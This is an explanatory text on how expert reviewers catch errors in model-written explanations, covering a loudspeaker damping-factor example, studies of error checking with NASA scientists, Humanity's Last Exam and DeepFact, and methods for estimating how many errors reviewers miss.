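1. The damping factor is the loudspeaker's impedance divided by the amplifier's output impedance.
2. When a bass note stops, the cone keeps moving, and its coil generates a current through the amplifier that brakes it.
3. With an 8-ohm loudspeaker, an output impedance of 0.08 ohms gives a damping factor of 100, and 0.008 ohms gives 1,000.
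4. The amplifier with a damping factor of 1,000 therefore brakes the cone ten times as strongly.
5. For tight bass, choose the amplifier with the higher damping factor.

Before reading this, an expert might have written that the braking current also has to pass through the coil, which has most of the resistance in the circuit. The advice depends on the braking mechanism and the factor of ten, so those are the essential claims. The exact impedances in sentence 3 matter less, since the advice would still hold if they were somewhat different.

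The mechanism is correct. For a given cone speed, the braking force is proportional to the current, and at bass frequencies the current is roughly inversely proportional to the total resistance of the circuit. Suppose the loudspeaker's data sheet gives a coil resistance of 6 ohms and the cable adds 0.1 ohms. Then

ratio of braking forces = (6 + 0.1 + 0.08) / (6 + 0.1 + 0.008) = 6.18 / 6.108 ≈ 1.012.

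The amplifier with the more expensive specification brakes the cone about 1% more strongly, not ten times as strongly. A calculation is safer here than a web search, which could easily lead to a product page advertising a high damping factor.

An expert can find the error even without the data sheet by considering an amplifier with no output impedance. Its damping factor would be infinite, so if sentence 4 were right, it would stop the cone instantly. But the resistance of the coil and cable would remain, so the braking would be only 0.1% stronger than at a damping factor of 1,000. By contrast, an output impedance of 4 ohms, which some valve amplifiers have, gives a damping factor of 2 and makes the braking about 40% weaker than it would be with no output impedance.

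The two extremes also show a condition missing from the explanation, that the damping factor matters only when the output impedance is a substantial part of the circuit's resistance. The specification leaves out the cable as well. With 0.1 ohms of cable resistance, damping factors of 100 and 1,000 fall to 44 and 74 at the loudspeaker.

The expert would record sentence 4 as a confusion of quantities, because it treats a ratio of impedances as an amount of braking, and sentence 5 as a dropped condition. Three levels of severity are probably enough: harmless, bad advice, and danger or damage. This explanation is bad advice, because a reader could pay for an improvement nobody would hear.

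### What specialists notice with and without a checklist

Martin-Boyle's team included three scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center with 15 to 40 years of experience, a language-model specialist and a researcher in human–computer interaction. Two of the scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers on aircraft noise and non-destructive testing. Mixtral, a fairly small and now outdated model, answered the questions after being given passages from the papers in its prompt. The team sorted the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine information, formatting problems and system failures.

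Knowledge of the subject changed what people noticed. Of the 49 labels in the team's first list, 15 came only from the scientists, 14 only from the language-model specialist and 20 from both. One answer about "BVI noise", for example, expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction". The rest of the explanation was consistent with that error, so a reader who didn't know the term would have had no reason to object.

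Ten other Langley scientists then wrote 12 questions each about three of their own papers. They commented freely on the answers, then worked through a list of 34 questions based on the scheme. The table shows how many of the ten reported some of the errors at each stage:

| Error | Unprompted | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
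| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Left out finer details | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

(The paper's text names only five of the eight in the last row.) The list helped most with invented citations, which software can often check by searching a library catalogue. It helped little with missing details, which most of the scientists had already noticed in at least one answer. No comparison group reread the answers without the list, so some of the gain may have come from rereading.

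Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that the scientists found the 34 questions tiring and differed in which errors they noticed. A short list of what a particular expert tends to skip would probably work better. The scientists had also written the papers, so they were as well placed as anyone to catch errors. A radio amateur checking an explanation of someone else's specialty will probably miss more.

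### How often are experts wrong?

Experts also make mistakes in the answers they write. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists. Other experts reviewed the questions but did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a research organization, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. It concluded that about 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

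The test's makers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own review. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the whole test. The 18% rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count an answer as disputed. Much of the gap between the makers' figure and FutureHouse's could therefore come from how each side handled disagreement. The makers argued that such hard questions need several experts, and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep revising.

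In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as released, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some corrections changed only the wording or the explanation, so these counts don't show that almost three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. This is weaker evidence that the corrections were right than it appears, because the reviewers had consulted models' answers while deciding what to correct.

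The explanations were less reliable than the answers. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, reviewers judged 38.2% of the answers and 66.4% of the explanations wrong. In mathematics the figures were 36.8% and 65.9%. An expert who checks only the final answer would miss many of these faults. In engineering, the reviewers could not judge roughly three-quarters of the explanations. They attempted corrections only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

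Specialists miss a lot even when they have more than five minutes. They answered only 65% of the GPQA questions in their own fields correctly, and the PhD students in the DeepFact experiment did no better at checking claims. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the others, and the students judged 87 of them (60.8%) correctly. Because 120 of the 143 contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The published figures imply that the students caught between 64 and 87 of the planted errors (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the 23 true claims they judged correctly.

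The students' accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9% after they saw the verdicts and reasons of three successively better AI checkers. Some of this improvement could have come from looking at the same claims again, which the study can't rule out because no group did so without an AI checker. In the first round with a checker, the student and the checker were both wrong about 16 claims, and the student corrected none of them.

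Expertise in a neighboring subject may not be enough. In a pilot, Huang's team asked specialists in training language models by trial and reward to check reports about document retrieval, and asked retrieval specialists to check reports about that kind of training. The specialists often worked more slowly and made more errors, although both subjects belong to the same small field. People who had moved on to another subject also struggled with recent work in their old one. These findings support choosing a checker from the exact subfield, but the paper gives no figures for either effect.

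### Measuring a checker with planted errors

A club can measure its expert's catch rate by hiding known errors among the explanations to check. Suppose it plants 20 errors and the expert finds 14 of them, along with nine real ones. Then

catch rate = 14/20 = 70%

real errors present ≈ 9/0.70 ≈ 13.

About four real errors therefore remain. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 planted errors. The true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, which would mean 11 to 19 real errors in total. The full uncertainty is wider, because chance also affected which real errors the expert found.

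The calculation assumes that the expert can't tell which errors were planted, that all nine unplanted "errors" are real, and that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. The last assumption is likely to fail for subtle errors. Suppose the expert catches 90% of wrong numbers and 30% of dropped conditions, and the collection contains ten of each. The expert finds nine wrong numbers and three dropped conditions. If the club planted only wrong numbers, it would estimate 12/0.9, or about 13 errors, when there are 20. Planting both kinds and estimating each separately would give 9/0.9 + 3/0.3 = 20.

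Software can easily supply plausible wrong facts. Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare 100 pairs of answers without knowing which answer in each pair came from an expert and which came from their software. The evaluators rated 85% of the pairs as ties. But earlier research found systematic differences between the errors models make and those people make, and the software mostly changed details instead of removing conditions.

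It is better to base planted errors on mistakes that models actually make. Huang's team listed such mistakes from a pilot, including reversed causes and missing qualifiers, and altered real sentences to match. This was fairly easy because the researchers only had to confirm that each change introduced an error. A radio specialist could do the same by deleting "lossless" from a correct explanation of matched circuits. The club should also include explanations it knows are correct, to measure false rejection, and remove every planted error before it publishes anything.

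The students knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. An expert who expects no test may be less alert, so a catch rate from a known test could overstate how many errors experts catch in everyday work.

### Estimating what two checkers both missed

Two experts can estimate the number of remaining errors without planting any, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one expert finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's errors. If that expert also found half of all the errors, the total is

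12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, which leaves about four that neither found. Small changes in the overlap change the estimated total a lot. With five shared errors it would be 24, and with seven it would be 17.

The method assumes that the experts work independently, that every reported error is real, and that finding one error doesn't make it more likely that the other expert will find it too. Subtle errors usually violate this last condition, because both experts find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Suppose a collection contains ten obvious errors, which each expert catches 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each catches 10% of the time. On average, each expert finds 11 errors and they share 8.3, so

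estimated total = 11 × 11 / 8.3 ≈ 15.

The collection contains 30 errors. The experts would think they had missed one when they had actually missed 16. If both had learned the same error from a handbook, neither would list it.

The estimate is also too low if one expert copies the other. Huang's team found that second reviewers with slightly different expertise often deferred to the main reviewer, which raised agreement without necessarily improving accuracy. If the experts divide the work, so that one checks calculations and the other checks history, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high. For niche explanations, the estimate is more likely to be too low, so it is best read as a rough minimum. Planting errors of the subtle kinds can reveal some of what both experts miss.

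### When experts disagree

A majority vote works badly for errors that are hard to notice. Suppose three experts each independently have a 30% chance of spotting a dropped condition. The chance that at least two spot it is 22%, which is worse than relying on one expert. The chance that at least one spots it is 66%. But rejecting an explanation whenever any expert objects causes more false rejections. If each expert wrongly rejects 5% of correct explanations, at least one of the three will reject about 14% of them.

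One objection should be enough to have an explanation checked again, but not to reject it. Each expert should give a reason and a source or calculation, and a third expert can then decide on the evidence. Zhai and colleagues corrected questions in a similar way. Two expert teams worked separately, and a third group chose or combined their corrections. When they could not settle a question from the evidence, they labeled it uncertain and noted what kind of specialist could resolve it. A club could do the same and report disputed explanations separately from wrong ones.

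Some disagreements are about what makes a good answer. The NASA scientists wanted different amounts of technical detail, and some considered detail necessary that others called verbose. If experts record false statements separately from a lack of detail, these differences don't affect the error count.

### Blinding, fatigue and cost

An expert who knows that an explanation came from a respected model, or that software flagged it as risky, may judge it differently. The club should hide the model's name, the risk score and the other expert's verdict until the expert has recorded a judgment. Huang's team hid the quality of each AI checker from the students and warned them that both they and the checkers made mistakes. The study had no unblinded group for comparison, so it is reasonable, but untested, to assume that blinding helps in this kind of work.

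Fatigue is easier to measure. In the DeepFact pilot, people concentrated well on the first several claims and less well after that, though the paper gives no rate. A club can compare the share of planted errors that people catch at the start and end of a session, and end sessions earlier if that share falls. Shuffling the explanations would keep the niche ones from all coming last.

The full DeepFact project took more than 400 expert hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At the average pay of about $30 an hour, each claim cost roughly $13. About two-thirds of the time on the main test set went into the first check, before the students saw any AI verdicts, which suggests a single check takes about 17 minutes per claim. At that speed, checking three essential claims in an explanation would take 50 minutes, and checking all twenty claims in a longer one would take more than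 five hours. Checking just three claims in each of the radio club's 100 explanations would take about 83 hours. DeepFact's claims often required a search through research papers, but a calculation like the one for damping factor takes a few minutes.
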